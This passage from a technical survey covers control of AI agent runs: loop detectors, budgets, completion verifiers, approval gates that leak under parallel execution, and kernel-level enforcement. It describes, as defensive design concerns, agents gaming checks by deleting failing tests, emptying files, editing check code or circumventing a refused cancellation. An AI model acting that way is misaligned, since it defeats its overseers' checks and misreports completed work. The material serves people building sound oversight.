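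One common stand-in compares calls and their results. Chen, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *DeLoop*, count step *t* as a looping action if

(*κ*(*a<sub>t</sub>*), *o<sub>t</sub>*) = (*κ*(*a<sub>i</sub>*), *o<sub>i</sub>*) for some earlier step *i*,

where *a* is the call, *o* is the result, and *κ* puts the call into a standard form so that spacing and the order of arguments don't matter. *TIDE* (2026) instead compares states of the environment. A cycle is a path that leads from a state back to the same state, and it counts as a loop only if the agent immediately goes through the same cycle again. The distinction matters because a single return to an earlier state can be useful, for instance when an agent backs out of a dead end.

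### How often agents loop

Chen and colleagues count a run as looping if it contains even one repeated call with the same result. They tested Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on CodeGym, which turns programming puzzles into tasks with tools. Long runs often outgrow the amount of text a model can take in, so a harness may replace the older part of the history with a summary. Summaries made loops much more common:

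| What the agent sees of its earlier steps | Runs with a loop |
|---|---|
| Full history | 29.0% |
| Summary once the history exceeds 4,096 tokens | 57.3% |
| Summary once the history exceeds 2,048 tokens | 64.7% |

These limits are far below what current agents can read, so the percentages are a poor guide to everyday use, but the mechanism probably carries over. Chen and colleagues took 300 points in these runs and asked the model for its next action, with and without the record of its latest completed call. The model repeated that call in 48.8% of samples without the record and 3.3% with it. Agents still looped in 62.7% of runs when the summary included a ledger of the actions they had tried, so keeping a record is not enough alone.

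Looping runs also fail more often. Across six Qwen and Gemini models, 59.5% of runs with a loop failed, compared with 33.4% of runs without one. For Gemini 3.1 Pro the figures were 48% and 12%. Hard tasks may produce both loops and failures, so the gap doesn't show how many failures the loops caused.

Chen and colleagues collected cases in which an agent looped and later did something else in the same run, then trained the model to prefer the later action. For Qwen3-8B, the share of looping runs fell from 57.3% to 6.1%, but task success rose only from 25.1% to 25.9%. For the larger Qwen3-32B, looping fell from 38.5% to 12.9% and success rose from 37.7% to 44.8%. The small model apparently looped because it didn't know how to solve the task, and breaking the loop didn't fix that. It still saved money, because the average run shrank from 15 steps to fewer than 5.

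A single loop can be expensive. In the forum post *Gemini 2.5 Pro*, a developer reported that an agent sometimes called the same tool for hours, in some cases for 37 hours. The developer also reported that 83 requests to the model in one day had cost more than £400. Each call succeeded, so no error stopped the run.

### Fingerprinting calls

The simplest detector counts identical calls. Bui (2026), in *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal*, describes one in OpenDev, an open-source programming agent. It computes a fingerprint (an MD5 hash) from each call's tool name and arguments, keeps the last 20 and acts when one occurs for the third time:

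```
on each proposed call:
    f = md5(tool name, arguments)
    add f to the window, which holds the last 20
    if f occurs at least 3 times in the window:
        if the agent has had no warning about f:
            skip the call and warn the agent
        otherwise:
            pause and ask the user: allow or break?
    otherwise pass the call on
```

With this detector in front of the airline's gate, a short run might look as follows.

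| Step | Proposed call | Times in window | What the harness does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `get_booking("K7Q2")` | 1 | Executes it |
| 2 | `cancel_reservation("K7Q2")` | 1 | Refuses it under the policy |
| 3 | `get_booking("K7Q2")` | 2 | Executes it |
| 4 | `cancel_reservation("K7Q2")` | 2 | Refuses it under the policy |
| 5 | `get_booking("K7Q2")` | 3 | Skips it and warns the agent |

A detector that looks only for identical calls in a row would miss this loop, because the agent alternates between calls. The window of 20 can catch a cycle of up to nine different calls, because the first call occurs for the third time at step 19. In a cycle of ten, the third occurrence comes at step 21, when the first has already left the window. The detector also has to count proposed calls rather than executed ones, or it would miss repeated attempts at a call the gate refuses.

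Bui's pseudocode differs from the description in the text. It checks whether *any* fingerprint in the window has reached a count of three, and it has no warning stage. If the agent responded to step 5 by proposing a transfer to a person, that version would pause the transfer too, because the three readings of the booking would still be in the window. An implementation needs to check only the current call's fingerprint, or clear the window after intervening.

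A small change in the arguments is enough to hide a loop. Suppose the tool for checking a flight takes the time of the request as an argument:

```
get_flight("BA117", requested_at="10:02:11")
get_flight("BA117", requested_at="10:02:19")
get_flight("BA117", requested_at="10:02:26")
```

The three calls do the same thing but have unrelated fingerprints. A cancellation with a free-text reason has the same problem, because the agent can word the reason differently each time. Leaving such fields out of the fingerprint fixes this. In OpenRouter's *doom loop detection*, developers can use the `loopKey` setting to choose which inputs to compare. Leaving out too much can cause false alarms. An agent that reads a long file page by page calls the same tool with a new offset each time, and if the fingerprint omits the offset, the detector would mistake these calls for a loop. *An Empirical Study of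 Harness Design for Coding Agents* (2026) uses a detector that counts consecutive identical calls, so a new offset ends the count.

Some repetition is legitimate. An agent waiting for a refund may call `refund_status("R88")` every minute and receive "pending" four times before the refund goes through. The fingerprint detector interrupts the agent at the third call. Comparing results as well as calls helps if the answer changes, say from 40% to 60% complete, but not if it stays "pending". PraisonAI's *doom loop detection* advises developers to raise the thresholds for such agents or turn off the detector for polling. A tool that waits for the refund to go through before returning would avoid the repeated calls.

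Another good reason for programming agents to repeat calls is that they run the same test command after each edit. OpenDev's rule, as described, would flag the third run even if every edit fixed something. A fingerprint that includes the current contents of the files would treat each of these test runs as new, but it would miss an agent that makes pointless edits between runs.

Chen and colleagues provide a rough measure of how often identical calls are useful. Among the repeated calls that untrained Qwen3-8B made under compression, 29.9% returned new information. A detector that flagged every repeat without checking the results would have wrongly flagged those calls. Waiting for a third occurrence may change that share, and it would differ for an agent that polls a lot. A detector that compares results can also fail, because a result that includes the current time looks new on every call.

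### Errors, states, tests and reasoning

Repeated errors can reveal a loop even when the agent changes its calls. Comparing error messages takes almost no compute. However, it will raise a false alarm when an agent looks for a file in several plausible places and gets "not found" each time, and it will miss a loop if the message includes a changing line number. Refusals by a gate are easier to count because the harness can identify the rule and the record involved. Three refusals of a cancellation for K7Q2 under the same rule indicate a retry loop, however the agent words its reasons. The count can still mislead when the agent is correcting its mistakes one at a time and each attempt breaks the same rule for a different reason.

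A harness can catch varied actions that change nothing by hashing the state after each step and looking for a run of identical hashes. zeptoclaw, an open-source assistant that operates a screen, raises an alert after three unchanged screens. Hashing a screen or a small folder takes little compute, but for a large database someone has to choose the relevant records. Reading leaves the state unchanged, so an agent that reads ten files before making an edit looks stalled. A clock on the screen or a growing log file changes the hash without any progress. An agent that makes an edit and then undoes it also changes the hash at every step, although comparing each state with all the earlier ones would expose the cycle, as in *TIDE*.

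Measuring progress on the task itself comes closer to what the operator wants to know. For a programming agent, this could be the share of tests that pass. If 14 of 20 tests pass after each of five different edits, the agent is probably stuck, even though its calls, files and perhaps error messages have changed. Running the tests takes time, which may be minutes for a large project. During a long restructuring, the pass rate can stay flat or fall until the last change is made. The rate can also rise without the code improving if the agent is able to delete failing tests. Customer service has no such measure by default, but a workflow graph like PolicyGuide's could supply one by recording how long a request has stayed at the same node.

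The agent's reasoning may repeat while its actions vary. A common measure of this repetition is Jaccard similarity, the number of items two texts share divided by the number that occur in either. If the items are words, "I will cancel the booking now" and "I will now cancel the booking" score 1. "Let me process the cancellation" describes the same plan but shares only "the" with the first sentence, out of ten distinct words between them, so it scores 0.1. Comparing words takes little compute and catches near-verbatim repetition, but it misses paraphrases. It also raises false alarms on repetitive work, such as entering 50 invoices, where similar reasoning at each step is normal.

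A language model can judge meaning, so it can recognise repetition even when the wording changes. In *The Cognitive Companion* (Khan and Khan, 2026), a model reviewed an agent's three most recent steps after every second step and labelled them as looping, drifting, stuck or on track. If it found a problem, it wrote guidance that the harness added to the agent's input. This required 10–12% more computation and reduced repetition by 52–62% on loop-prone tasks. On more structured tasks, the effect was neutral or negative. Agents with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters did not produce measurably better work, even when they received the guidance.

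Khan and Khan also tried a simple classifier that detects degraded steps from the agent's internal activations while it generates text, so it needs no extra model call. Its best AUC was 0.84, which means it usually ranked a degraded step above a healthy one. That figure is optimistic because it is the best result among several layers of the network. The classifier also had only 35 examples, labelled by an automatic stand-in for human judgement. The main experiment ran each of six reasoning tasks three times per condition. Khan and Khan call their work a feasibility study, and it provides little evidence about agents that use tools.

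There are few other measurements of how often progress detectors are right. A proper study would need recorded runs in which someone had marked the steps where the agent was stuck. *Step-level Optimization for Efficient Computer-use Agents* (2026) includes a prompt that asks a model to mark these steps and give a reason for each. Once people had checked a sample of the labels, researchers could use them to compare many detectors with little effort.

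### Stuck detectors in open-source agents

Several open-source agents come with a detector. According to OpenHands' *agent stuck detector*, the programming agent checks the history since the user's last message and can halt the run automatically. Besides repeated and alternating calls, it looks for three or more messages in a row without user input, and for repeated errors caused by a history that is too long for the model. Comments in koda-core, a component of another agent, give a second-hand account of the detector in Gemini CLI, Google's command-line programming agent. Vstorm's *Stuck Loop Detection* documents a detector that is on by default, while OpenRouter's is off by default.

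| Detector | What it compares | When it acts |
|---|---|---|
| OpenHands | The call, the agent's stated thought and the result | 4 identical steps, 3 repeated errors or 6 alternations |
| Gemini CLI, according to koda-core | Tool name and arguments | 5 identical calls in a row |
| OpenDev (Bui) | Tool name and arguments | 3 identical calls among the last 20 |
| Vstorm | Tool name and arguments | 3 identical calls in a row |
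| zeptoclaw | The screen, and separately the action | 3 unchanged screens, or 3 identical actions among the last 8 |

The thresholds seem to rest on judgement rather than measurement. The developers of koda-core, for example, chose a threshold of five to match Gemini CLI. They argue correctly that an ordinary cycle of reading, editing and testing never triggers it, but neither does an agent that repeats the same three steps forever. OpenHands would catch a two-step alternation but may miss a plain repetition, because it compares the thought accompanying each action as well as the action itself. The same command with a differently worded reason therefore counts as new.

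Some loops come from the harness rather than the model. A developer might have one agent write a report and a second agent send it back until it is good enough. A limit on the first agent's turns does not limit how often the second one returns the report. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (2026) presents IAL-Scan, a program that searches an agent's source code before the agent runs. It looks for paths that can keep triggering model calls, tool calls or memory growth without an effective way to stop. It cannot predict whether a model will repeat itself within the code's limits, so it complements a runtime detector.

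### From a warning to a stop

Since every detector raises false alarms, most systems begin with a mild response and become stricter if the pattern continues. A mistaken warning only gives the agent a few extra lines to read, but stopping the agent by mistake can ruin the whole task. The usual steps, from mildest to strictest, are to warn the agent, make it form a new plan, take away the tool, ask a person and end the run.

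In Guo, Reddy and colleagues' *RADAgent* (2026), an open model with 30 billion parameters runs a 16-step genetics pipeline. When the model repeated an identical call, the harness prompted it to stop using tools and write its summary. This ended the loop in 12 of 14 cases, and in the other two the model continued to its limit of 200 calls. Of the 12 pipeline steps where the loop ended, 8 succeeded and 4 failed, including all 3 at the stage that assembles the genetic catalogue.

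With only fourteen cases from six sessions, the true rate is very uncertain and could easily be as low as 60%. To isolate the effect, Guo and colleagues also tested the nudge on two simulated models, but one was programmed to loop until nudged and the other to loop regardless, so their programming determined the results. The prompt probably helped partly because it asked for something easy. The pipeline's model had often finished the work but kept calling tools, so it only had to report the result.

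An agent stuck in the middle of a task needs a new approach, which is harder to prompt for. Chen and colleagues had Qwen3-8B reflect on its situation whenever it got stuck. The share of looping runs fell only from 57.3% to 55.3%, and task success went from 25.1% to 24.3%. A harness can instead bring in a stronger model. OpenRouter's detector can run the next turn on one and then switch back to the cheaper model, up to a fixed number of times per conversation. After a summary has replaced part of the history, restoring the record of the latest calls may also help, since the model rarely repeated a call whose record was in its context. OpenClaw's *loop detection* includes a separate guard for loops that persist after this kind of compression.

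The wording of the warning matters when a gate's refusal causes the loop. OpenDev's example warning includes the advice to "try a different approach", which is useful if the agent keeps reading a file that doesn't exist. After a refused cancellation, the same advice could encourage the agent to get around the refusal by upgrading the ticket to business class and then cancelling it. The harness can check whether a refusal or an error preceded the loop and choose the warning accordingly.

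Blocking the repeated call is stricter, because the agent can't ignore it, but the agent may keep proposing the call. Chen and colleagues tested a blocker that refused repeated calls and returned the earlier result. With the blocker, Qwen3-8B proposed a call it had already made in 71.3% of tasks, compared with 69.8% without it, and task success was 25.3% instead of 25.1%. The blocker prevents duplicate effects, such as a second payment, and avoids running the tool again. The model still uses tokens on the repeated proposals. Removing the tool from the agent's list would prevent these too, but the agent may need the same tool for another record.

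If the agent ignores a warning, OpenDev pauses and asks the user, because a person can tell a loop from legitimate polling. If the user chooses "allow", the call runs once and the detector becomes active again. If the user chooses "break", the agent receives guidance and starts afresh. This works only if someone is watching and false alarms are rare. According to comments in koda-core, Gemini CLI asks the model to take a step back at the first detection and stops the run at the second. A stopped task can still succeed when retried. The developer with the £400 bill ran the same prompt again a few minutes later, and it finished within seconds.

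For booking K7Q2, the harness can skip most of these steps, because it knows that the refusal is final. It could count refusals by rule and booking, and respond like this:

1. After the first refusal, give the reason and add that no retry will succeed.
2. After the second, withdraw `cancel_reservation` for this booking only, and tell the agent to explain the policy or offer a transfer.
3. If the agent makes three more calls without writing to the customer, transfer her to a person, along with the reason for the refusal.

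The second step still lets the agent cancel another booking if the policy allows that cancellation. The third step would interrupt an agent that was looking up something useful for her, but she would still get an answer.

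## Ending a run: budgets, termination and proof of completion

A progress detector like OpenDev's misses a loop when the agent cycles through ten different calls or rewords its arguments each time. A budget stops the run even if the loop goes undetected. For example, a harness can start a counter at 200, subtract one before every model call, refuse further calls at zero and never add anything back. The run can then make at most 200 model calls, whatever the agent proposes.

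By Ray's theorem, a gate cannot enforce "the run eventually ends", but it can enforce "the run makes at most 200 model calls". An agent that starts looping after 10 calls can still waste the other 190, so a loop detector is useful for saving money. The harness also needs a timeout for each call, because a tool that never returns could hang the run before it reaches the limit.

### What each limit leaves open

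| Limit on | What can still grow |
|---|---|
| Steps | The length and price of each model call, and how much a single action changes |
| Tokens | Waiting time, fees for tools, effects on the outside world |
| Money | Time, free actions, and any service whose charges the harness can't see |
| Time | The number of calls and actions that agents make in parallel |
| External effects | Reading and reasoning, and what they cost |

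An operator needs several limits because a single limit can leave other actions unrestricted. An agent can stay within a limit of 25 steps and still email 10,000 customers in one of them, and a cap on refunds doesn't stop it from searching for flights all night. The harness has to apply these limits before the agent acts. If 1,000 tokens remain and the next call could use 8,000, a check after the call comes too late. Agents that run in parallel must also reserve their share of the budget first, or two of them may try to use the same remaining amount.

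Limits at different levels multiply. Suppose a workflow has 5 stages, allows 4 attempts at each and permits 25 steps per attempt, with one model call per step. None of these numbers looks large, but together they allow

5 × 4 × 25 = 500 model calls.

Even that total holds only if every repetition passes through one of the three counters. If the software that contacts the model sends each failed request up to three times, the provider may receive 1,500 requests while the harness counts 500. If every step can start a sub-agent with its own 25 steps, the sub-agents can add 12,500 calls. If a reviewer agent can send the finished workflow back to the first stage any number of times, the total has no bound, even though every stage stays within its limits.

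One shared counter for the whole task closes these gaps if every layer draws on it before calling a model. The counter has to be stored outside the running program, because a crash and restart would otherwise reset it. The smaller limits are still useful because they keep one difficult stage from using up the whole budget.

### Loops without a bound in real projects

*When Agents Do Not Stop*, from July 2026, measures how often developers leave such gaps. Its program, IAL-Scan, works in six steps:

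1. It translates code written for eight agent frameworks into a common description of model calls, tool calls, loops, limits and stored state.
2. It draws these as a graph. The graph includes connections that the framework creates by itself, such as the return from a tool to the model.
3. It finds groups of nodes in which each node can reach every other, because execution can go round such a group repeatedly.
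4. It keeps the groups that can repeat something costly or make the stored history grow.
5. It identifies what decides whether another round begins, and checks whether a fixed limit covers the entire cycle.
6. A language model discards candidates that appear harmless, and people review the rest.

An exit that depends on the model's output doesn't count as a limit. One confirmed case is in a virtual assistant template that NVIDIA published. If the model returns an empty answer, the code adds the message "Respond with a real output" to the conversation and calls the model again. The loop ends when the model gives a usable answer, but nothing limits the number of tries, and each one makes the conversation longer and more expensive.

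The analysis found 340 candidates in 6,549 projects. The language model reduced these to 74, and reviewers confirmed 68 failures in 47 projects, a precision of 91.9%. Unlimited retries, unlimited tool calls and conversations between agents with no turn limit accounted for 47 of the 68 failures. All six false alarms were real cycles with a limit that the program failed to recognise, such as a framework's default of three iterations.

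The confirmed cases make up 0.7% of the projects, but the true share may be higher. Reviewers found seven more failures among the alerts of two other methods, and nobody searched the remaining code by hand. The filtering also varied across three runs on the same 340 candidates, keeping 68, 64 and 60 of the confirmed failures. However, reviewers confirmed the failures by reading code, which shows that a limit is missing but not that any user's run went on for hours.

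### A bound computed before the run

A workflow that can send work back needs a limit on how often it does so. Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Bounded Loops*, calculate the worst case for such workflows in advance. Each stage has a worker, usually an agent, a check on its work and a maximum number of attempts. If a late stage fails, the harness may reopen an earlier stage and everything that depends on it, with their attempts restored. This is a repair. If stage *v* allows *m<sub>v</sub>* attempts and the whole run allows *R* repairs, the total number of attempts is at most

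(*R* + 1) × Σ *m<sub>v</sub>*.

Five stages with four attempts each allow 20 attempts without repairs and 60 with two repairs. At 25 model calls per attempt, 60 attempts use 1,500 calls. An operator can read these numbers from the configuration file before authorising the run.

Because a repair adds attempts back, the proof uses two numbers, the repairs left and the attempts left, which start here at (2, 20). Each attempt lowers the second number, to (2, 19), (2, 18) and so on. A repair may raise the second number but always lowers the first, for example from (2, 7) to (1, 20). If the pairs are ordered by the first number and then by the second, every attempt and every repair produces a smaller pair. Pairs of whole numbers that never go below zero cannot keep getting smaller forever in this order, so the run ends.

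The argument assumes that every attempt and check finishes, and that the run isn't waiting for a person's approval. It also requires a single repair counter for the whole run that repairs can't refill and restarts can't erase. When Bhardwaj and colleagues changed their harness to count repairs in memory instead of in its permanent log, the test for a restarted run never finished.

They also argue that separate repair counters for each stage would let two stages reopen each other forever. This happens only if a repair refills those counters too. Counters that never refill would still allow only a finite number of repairs, although a single counter is easier to check.

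The formula limits the number of attempts, but a programming agent can make any number of model calls in one attempt. The formula therefore limits spending only when each attempt has its own ceiling, and the harness has optional token ceilings for this. If a model provider doesn't report token use, the harness treats the cost as unknown rather than zero, and a spending cap then stops the run.

### A limit that nothing enforced

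Bhardwaj and colleagues found that their harness's time limits could not stop an attempt that was already running. All 69 workflows in their catalogue declared a time limit, and the harness displayed and recorded it but checked it only between attempts. One workflow with a 120-second limit ran a single attempt for more than 300 seconds, until an unrelated default stopped it.

The faulty enforcement had also hidden unrealistic limits. In 65 of the workflows, the limit was 60 seconds for ten attempts. The scripted test worker needed 0.4 seconds per attempt, so every test passed. Real agents took a median of 48 seconds, so a working limit would have stopped almost all of them during their first or second attempt. The team recalculated the limits at 90 seconds per attempt. They recommend asking, for every declared limit, which test would fail if someone deleted the code that enforces it.

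The repaired limit stops the worker in the middle of an attempt but lets a check finish, because an unfinished check gives no verdict. A run can therefore last at most the declared time plus the time allowed for one check. In the released version the two are equal, so a run with a ten-minute limit can last twenty minutes.

### Who decides that the work is finished

A budget ends a run but doesn't show that the task is complete. Many harnesses rely on the agent's own report that it has finished. Bhardwaj and colleagues cite the documentation of an open-source harness from DeepSeek, which calls completion "worker self-declaration" and leaves an independent check for later.

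Their own harness puts a verification gate on completion. It reports a run as done only if the log contains a passing verdict for every stage. It stores the worker's claim of success, but the code never reads it. The harness also stops the run if the worker changes the check's code or reference data. Each log entry includes a hash of the one before, so a later edit to an old entry breaks the chain. No later entry contains the final entry's hash, so someone has to keep a copy of that hash elsewhere.

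The check can pass the work, reject it or report that it is unable to judge. When a file is unreadable, the right verdict depends on who was supposed to write it. If the worker was, the check rejects the work and the worker tries again. If the file is the check's own reference data, trying again can't help, so the run stops with an error. Before the team adopted this rule, 24 of their checks reported that they were unable to judge when they should have rejected bad work. As a result, 84 of 233 test cases dropped out of the error statistics, which made the checks look better than they were.

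A check can also pass because there is nothing to examine. In one workflow, the agent had to repair a set of accounts, and the check required that debits equal credits and that every transaction have a category. An empty file satisfies both conditions, so the agent could have passed by deleting the accounts. The check "no forbidden cancellation took place" for booking K7Q2 has the same weakness, because an agent that never answers the customer would pass it. A better check would also require a message explaining the refusal or a transfer to a person.

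### Faults that the gates had not met

Bhardwaj and colleagues measured how often their gates accept bad work by deliberately damaging finished results from 57 workflows. One set of faults was mechanical: emptying each file, filling it with blank space or replacing its text with filler. A smaller set came from AI agents that knew the purpose of a workflow but had not seen its check. The testing exposed 47 defects in the gates. After repairs, the gates accepted none of the 171 files with mechanical faults or the 38 that the agents had altered.

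The team then froze the gates and tried a new family of faults that kept a file's structure but removed its content. For example, a contract kept its headings but not its clauses, or a program kept its functions but they no longer did anything. The gates accepted 14 of 60 such files, or 23.3% (95% interval 14.4% to 35.4%). The first count was 21 of 67, but the team removed seven cases in which the altered file still met the requirement. For instance, an emptied test file still meets a requirement that it contain no delays.

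Three of the 14 were legal documents with headings but no text beneath them. The team had already found and fixed the same defect in another document's gate, but had not checked similar gates. The original faults could not reveal the defect because they deleted the headings too.

The earlier zero therefore meant only that the gates had no remaining weakness to the faults used to repair them, and it did not estimate how they would handle other mistakes. The 23.3% figure also does not estimate how much bad work from real agents would pass, since nobody knows how often agents produce hollow documents. An operator can learn more from a new kind of fault, applied before any repairs, than from a thousand more of the old kind. The same people built the harness, the workflows, the gates and most of the faults, and they did not compare their harness with others.

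Allowing more attempts can increase both the cost of a run and the chance of a false completion. If a gate accepts bad work 5% of the time and its errors are independent, the chance that it accepts at least one bad submission is 18.5% over four attempts and 40% over ten. The real chance may be higher, because a worker that reads each rejection can learn to satisfy the check without improving the work.

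### Runs wrongly reported as complete

A high acceptance rate is weak evidence that the accepted work is correct. *Verify-Gated Completion as Admission Control in a Governed Multi-Agent Runtime* (Nguyen and Tran, 2026) describes a system in which workers propose completion and a verifier that cannot edit the work decides whether to accept it. The verifier does not accept the work if evidence is missing, nobody is responsible for the task or a question remains open. Of 1,800 verification events with a known outcome, 1,791 (99.5%) ended in acceptance.

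That figure counts the verifier's own decisions, and Nguyen and Tran say it isn't a rate of task success. Nearly 98% of the records came from one reporting source, and only 17 came from real operation. Nguyen and Tran also ran an advisory checker alongside the verifier that couldn't block anything. Only 2 of the 518 blocks it recommended were correct, so letting it block would have held up a lot of finished work.

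A better test checks whether each accepted run actually succeeded. *How Do Agent Harnesses Create Value?* (Zhang, Xu and Chen, 2026) does this on τ²-bench, where a scoring program determines success. After each run, the same model that had acted as the agent served as the verifier. It read at most the last eight messages, each cut to 300 characters, and could not see the database.

| | Retail | Airline |
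|---|---|---|
| Wrong runs that the verifier rejected | 83 of 137 (61%) | 25 of 41 (61%) |
| Correct runs that the verifier rejected | 16 of 92 (17%) | 7 of 17 (41%) |

Zhang and colleagues call a run a false pass if it ends as though complete and the verifier doesn't reject it, but the result is wrong. On retail tasks, the verifier's rejections reduced false passes from 57.2% of runs to 21.0%, for less than one cent per run. But nearly two in five of the runs that still counted as complete were wrong. The airline figures come from a pilot with six tasks, too few to establish how often the verifier rejects correct work on airline tasks.

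The verifier ran after the last action, so it could change which results the harness accepted but not how often the agents succeeded. Combining planning, repair, memory and verification reduced false passes only slightly more than the verifier alone (49.8 against 48.4 percentage points), at about twelve times the added cost. These calculations count a correct run as a success even when the verifier rejects it, so they leave out the cost of having a person examine the 17% of correct retail runs that the verifier held back.

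A check at the end of a run also comes too late to prevent harm. If the agent has refunded the wrong order, rejecting the run keeps the harness from reporting success but doesn't recover the money. A completion check therefore can't replace gates on individual actions.

### What a stopped run leaves behind

Suppose an airline cancels a customer's flight, and an agent is to refund the ticket and book a replacement. The shared budget runs out after the agent has requested the refund but before it has booked the new flight. A bare "budget exceeded" would leave the next agent or employee to work out what happened. A useful record might read:

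```
status:    stopped; all 200 model calls used
done:      old booking cancelled, confirmed in the database
unknown:   refund R91 requested, no reply received
not done:  replacement flight
next:      look up R91 before requesting any refund
owner:     duty manager
```

The "unknown" line prevents the most expensive mistake, which is refunding a customer twice. A request that timed out may still have gone through, so a new run that repeats it could pay the customer again. Giving each refund a fixed identifier that the payment system accepts only once would also protect against this.

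Nguyen and Tran require a similar record whenever their verifier blocks a task that someone could still complete. The record lists the type of error, the number of retries, the next action and the person or agent responsible for it. Their design treats a return to a safe earlier state as a separate outcome, not a success. Nguyen and Tran can't show that such a return works, because their data contain no real case of one.

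Undoing partial effects is often harder than stopping. For example, the harness may be able to rebook a cancelled seat, but perhaps only at a higher fare. Each correction is a new action with its own effects, so it has to pass the same gates. The list of effects is reliable only once every tool and sub-agent has stopped, and some frameworks' stop commands do not ensure this.

Writing the report also takes time and tokens, so Bhardwaj and colleagues reserve part of the budget for it. With a limit of 600 seconds and a reserve of 60, the worker has to stop its task after 540 seconds and can use the rest to describe what it tried. If this last turn fails, the run loses only the reserve, and its outcome stays the same. An emergency stop by the operator skips this turn.

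The worker's description is still its own account, so the harness should take the list of completed actions from its own log. The log also has to show whether the worker ran at all. Bhardwaj and colleagues found a run that had apparently failed four times, but each time the agent program had failed to load its configuration and exited without doing anything. A new run with a larger budget would have failed in the same way.

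If a person approves more work, the next run can continue from the saved state with a new budget. If the harness restarts the task by itself, it has to carry over the old counter, because otherwise the restart is a retry that no limit covers.

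## Making sure no action escapes the check

The guarantee of every gate described so far depends on complete mediation, meaning that no action can bypass the check. A budget of 200 model calls, for example, limits only the calls that its counter records. Complete mediation can fail even when nobody is trying to defeat it. A framework may start two actions at once and pause only one of them, or a permitted command may do more than its name suggests. Another agent may change the facts just after the check has read them, and the check itself may crash.

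### An approval that pauses only one branch

Suppose an airline's AI agent proposes two tool calls in the same turn. One refunds a ticket and needs a supervisor's approval, and the other emails the customer that the refund is on its way. Many frameworks run such calls in parallel, so the email goes out while the refund is paused for approval. If the supervisor then rejects the refund, the email can't be recalled.

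*Stop Means Stop* tests approval, cancellation and timeout in six open-source frameworks: LangGraph for Python, LangGraph for JavaScript, LlamaIndex Workflows, Microsoft Agent Framework, the OpenAI Agents SDK and CrewAI. The tests need no language model. Each is a minimal workflow whose tool writes to a log when its action would take effect, so the log shows whether the action came before or after the stop.

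| What an operator would expect | What happened |
|---|---|
| Nothing else takes effect while an approval is pending | A parallel action took effect in all five frameworks that ask before acting |
| Resuming a run does not repeat finished actions | Both versions of LangGraph repeated them, and three other frameworks did not |
| Nothing takes effect after a cancellation | In all six, at least one kind of tool finished its action afterwards |
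| Nothing takes effect after a timeout | Three frameworks let the action finish after reporting the timeout, and CrewAI reported it only once the action had finished |

CrewAI is missing from the first row because it collects a person's feedback only after a tool has run. None of the frameworks formally guarantees that one approval stops everything, so the results show a mismatch between the names and what the software does, rather than proven bugs.

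The mismatch arises in LangGraph because it runs a workflow in steps, starts every branch that is ready in the same step, and pauses only when the step ends. In 1,000 randomly generated workflows, all 577 actions that shared a step with the approval request took effect during the pause. None of the 331 parallel actions in later steps or the 363 actions placed after the approval did. A developer can therefore keep the email from going out during the pause by placing it after the approval, or by running actions one at a time and giving up the parallelism.

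Real models can trigger the problem. Four models were tested on LangGraph with three tasks that tend to make them propose several calls at once. The action that mattered took effect during the pause in 215 of 1,200 runs. This happened in 133 of GPT-4o's 300 runs and in none of the runs with DeepSeek's model. Every run in which a model proposed the calls together leaked, largely because the test put the action beside the approval instead of after it. In 431 turns from τ-bench conversations, GPT-4o and Claude never combined a change with a harmless lookup, but GPT-4o put two or more changes into 9 of the 52 batches that contained any changes. The leak is therefore probably rare in this kind of customer service, but nothing in the framework prevents it.

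### A gate outside the framework

The repair in *Stop Means Stop* is SoundGate, a small program that runs separately from the framework. A wrapper of about 20 lines of code around the tools submits each action to SoundGate and carries it out only if SoundGate returns "release". Each submission identifies the run and includes a key, such as `refund:R91`, that stays the same if the framework repeats the action.

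```
on submit(run, key, needs_approval):
    refuse if someone has cancelled run
    refuse if the gate has already released (run, key)
    refuse if someone has rejected (run, key)
    hold   if needs_approval, until someone decides
    otherwise record (run, key) as released, and release it
```

If LangGraph repeats a refund after a pause, the gate detects the repeated key and refuses the duplicate. If a tool keeps running after its run is cancelled, the gate refuses any action it then submits. The email in the airline example waits only if its wrapper marks it as needing approval, while lookups continue without waiting. With the gate in place, none of the 1,200 runs leaked. In 20 retail episodes with automatic approval, the gate released all 20 legitimate changes and added a median of 1.1 milliseconds to each.

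The specification has four conditions: no action that needs approval goes out before a decision, no rejected action goes out, no action goes out twice, and nothing goes out from a cancelled run. The proof tool Verus confirmed that a mathematical model of the gate meets these conditions when requests arrive one at a time. A model checker then examined every order in which concurrent requests could arrive in small cases, the largest with about 75 million states. Another proof extended the result to any number of runs and keys.

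These proofs concern the model, not the program that runs. A test harness ran the same 12 million random operations on both and found no difference in their results, which is strong evidence that they match but not a proof. Another tool checked how the program itself handles two competing requests. This work exposed two defects that earlier tests had missed. In one, resubmitting a held action without the approval flag released it, and a later approval could release it again.

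The proofs don't cover actions that never reach the gate, and they assume that the compiler, the operating system and the network code work correctly. They don't establish that the approver is honest or attentive, or that anyone will ever decide on a held action. SoundGate doesn't check whether an action complies with a policy, so it complements the policy gates of earlier sections.

### Getting every action to the gate

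A wrapper protects only the tools that developers remember to wrap. A program that scans the code for unwrapped calls can catch some omissions, but it misses calls that the software selects at runtime. A more reliable method is to have the operating system restrict the tool's process so that its only network connection leads to the gate. A forgotten wrapper then causes an error the first time the tool runs, instead of an unchecked action that nobody notices.

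All five Python frameworks passed the SoundGate tests under this kind of confinement. A real deployment would also need a trusted component beyond the gate to deliver approved actions, because the confined tool can't reach the outside world itself. Network rules don't cover files or memory that the tool shares with other programs, so those need their own restrictions. *Stop Means Stop* demonstrates such restrictions on Linux only.

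### One command, many effects

The commit gate described earlier holds a call named `commit` until the log shows a successful test run. But if the agent runs the project's release script, and the script commits the code as one of its steps, the harness checks only the shell command that started the script. That command is permitted, so the script can commit the code even if the log shows no successful test run.

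Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ActPlane*, move the check into the kernel, the core of the operating system, which handles every program start, file access and network connection. They use eBPF, a Linux facility that runs small checking programs inside the kernel when such events occur. In plain words, their rule for the example is:

```
when the agent, or any program it started, runs "git commit":
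    stop it unless the tests have succeeded
    since the last change to the source code
```

ActPlane labels the agent's process, and every process started from it inherits the label, so the rule also applies inside the release script. Labels also spread through files. A program that reads a password file acquires that file's label, and a rule can then block the program from opening a network connection.

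A rule can "block" an operation before it happens, "kill" the process after the operation, or "notify" the agent with a message while letting the operation through. Only "block" is a hard gate. *Enforcement of In-Kernel Stateful Security Policies via eBPF* (2026) makes a similar distinction in its policy language, which rejects policies that would require the kernel to prevent an event it can only observe.

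To find out how many real policies the kernel can enforce, Zheng and colleagues examined the instruction files that 64 popular software projects provide for agents. They found 1,361 policies:

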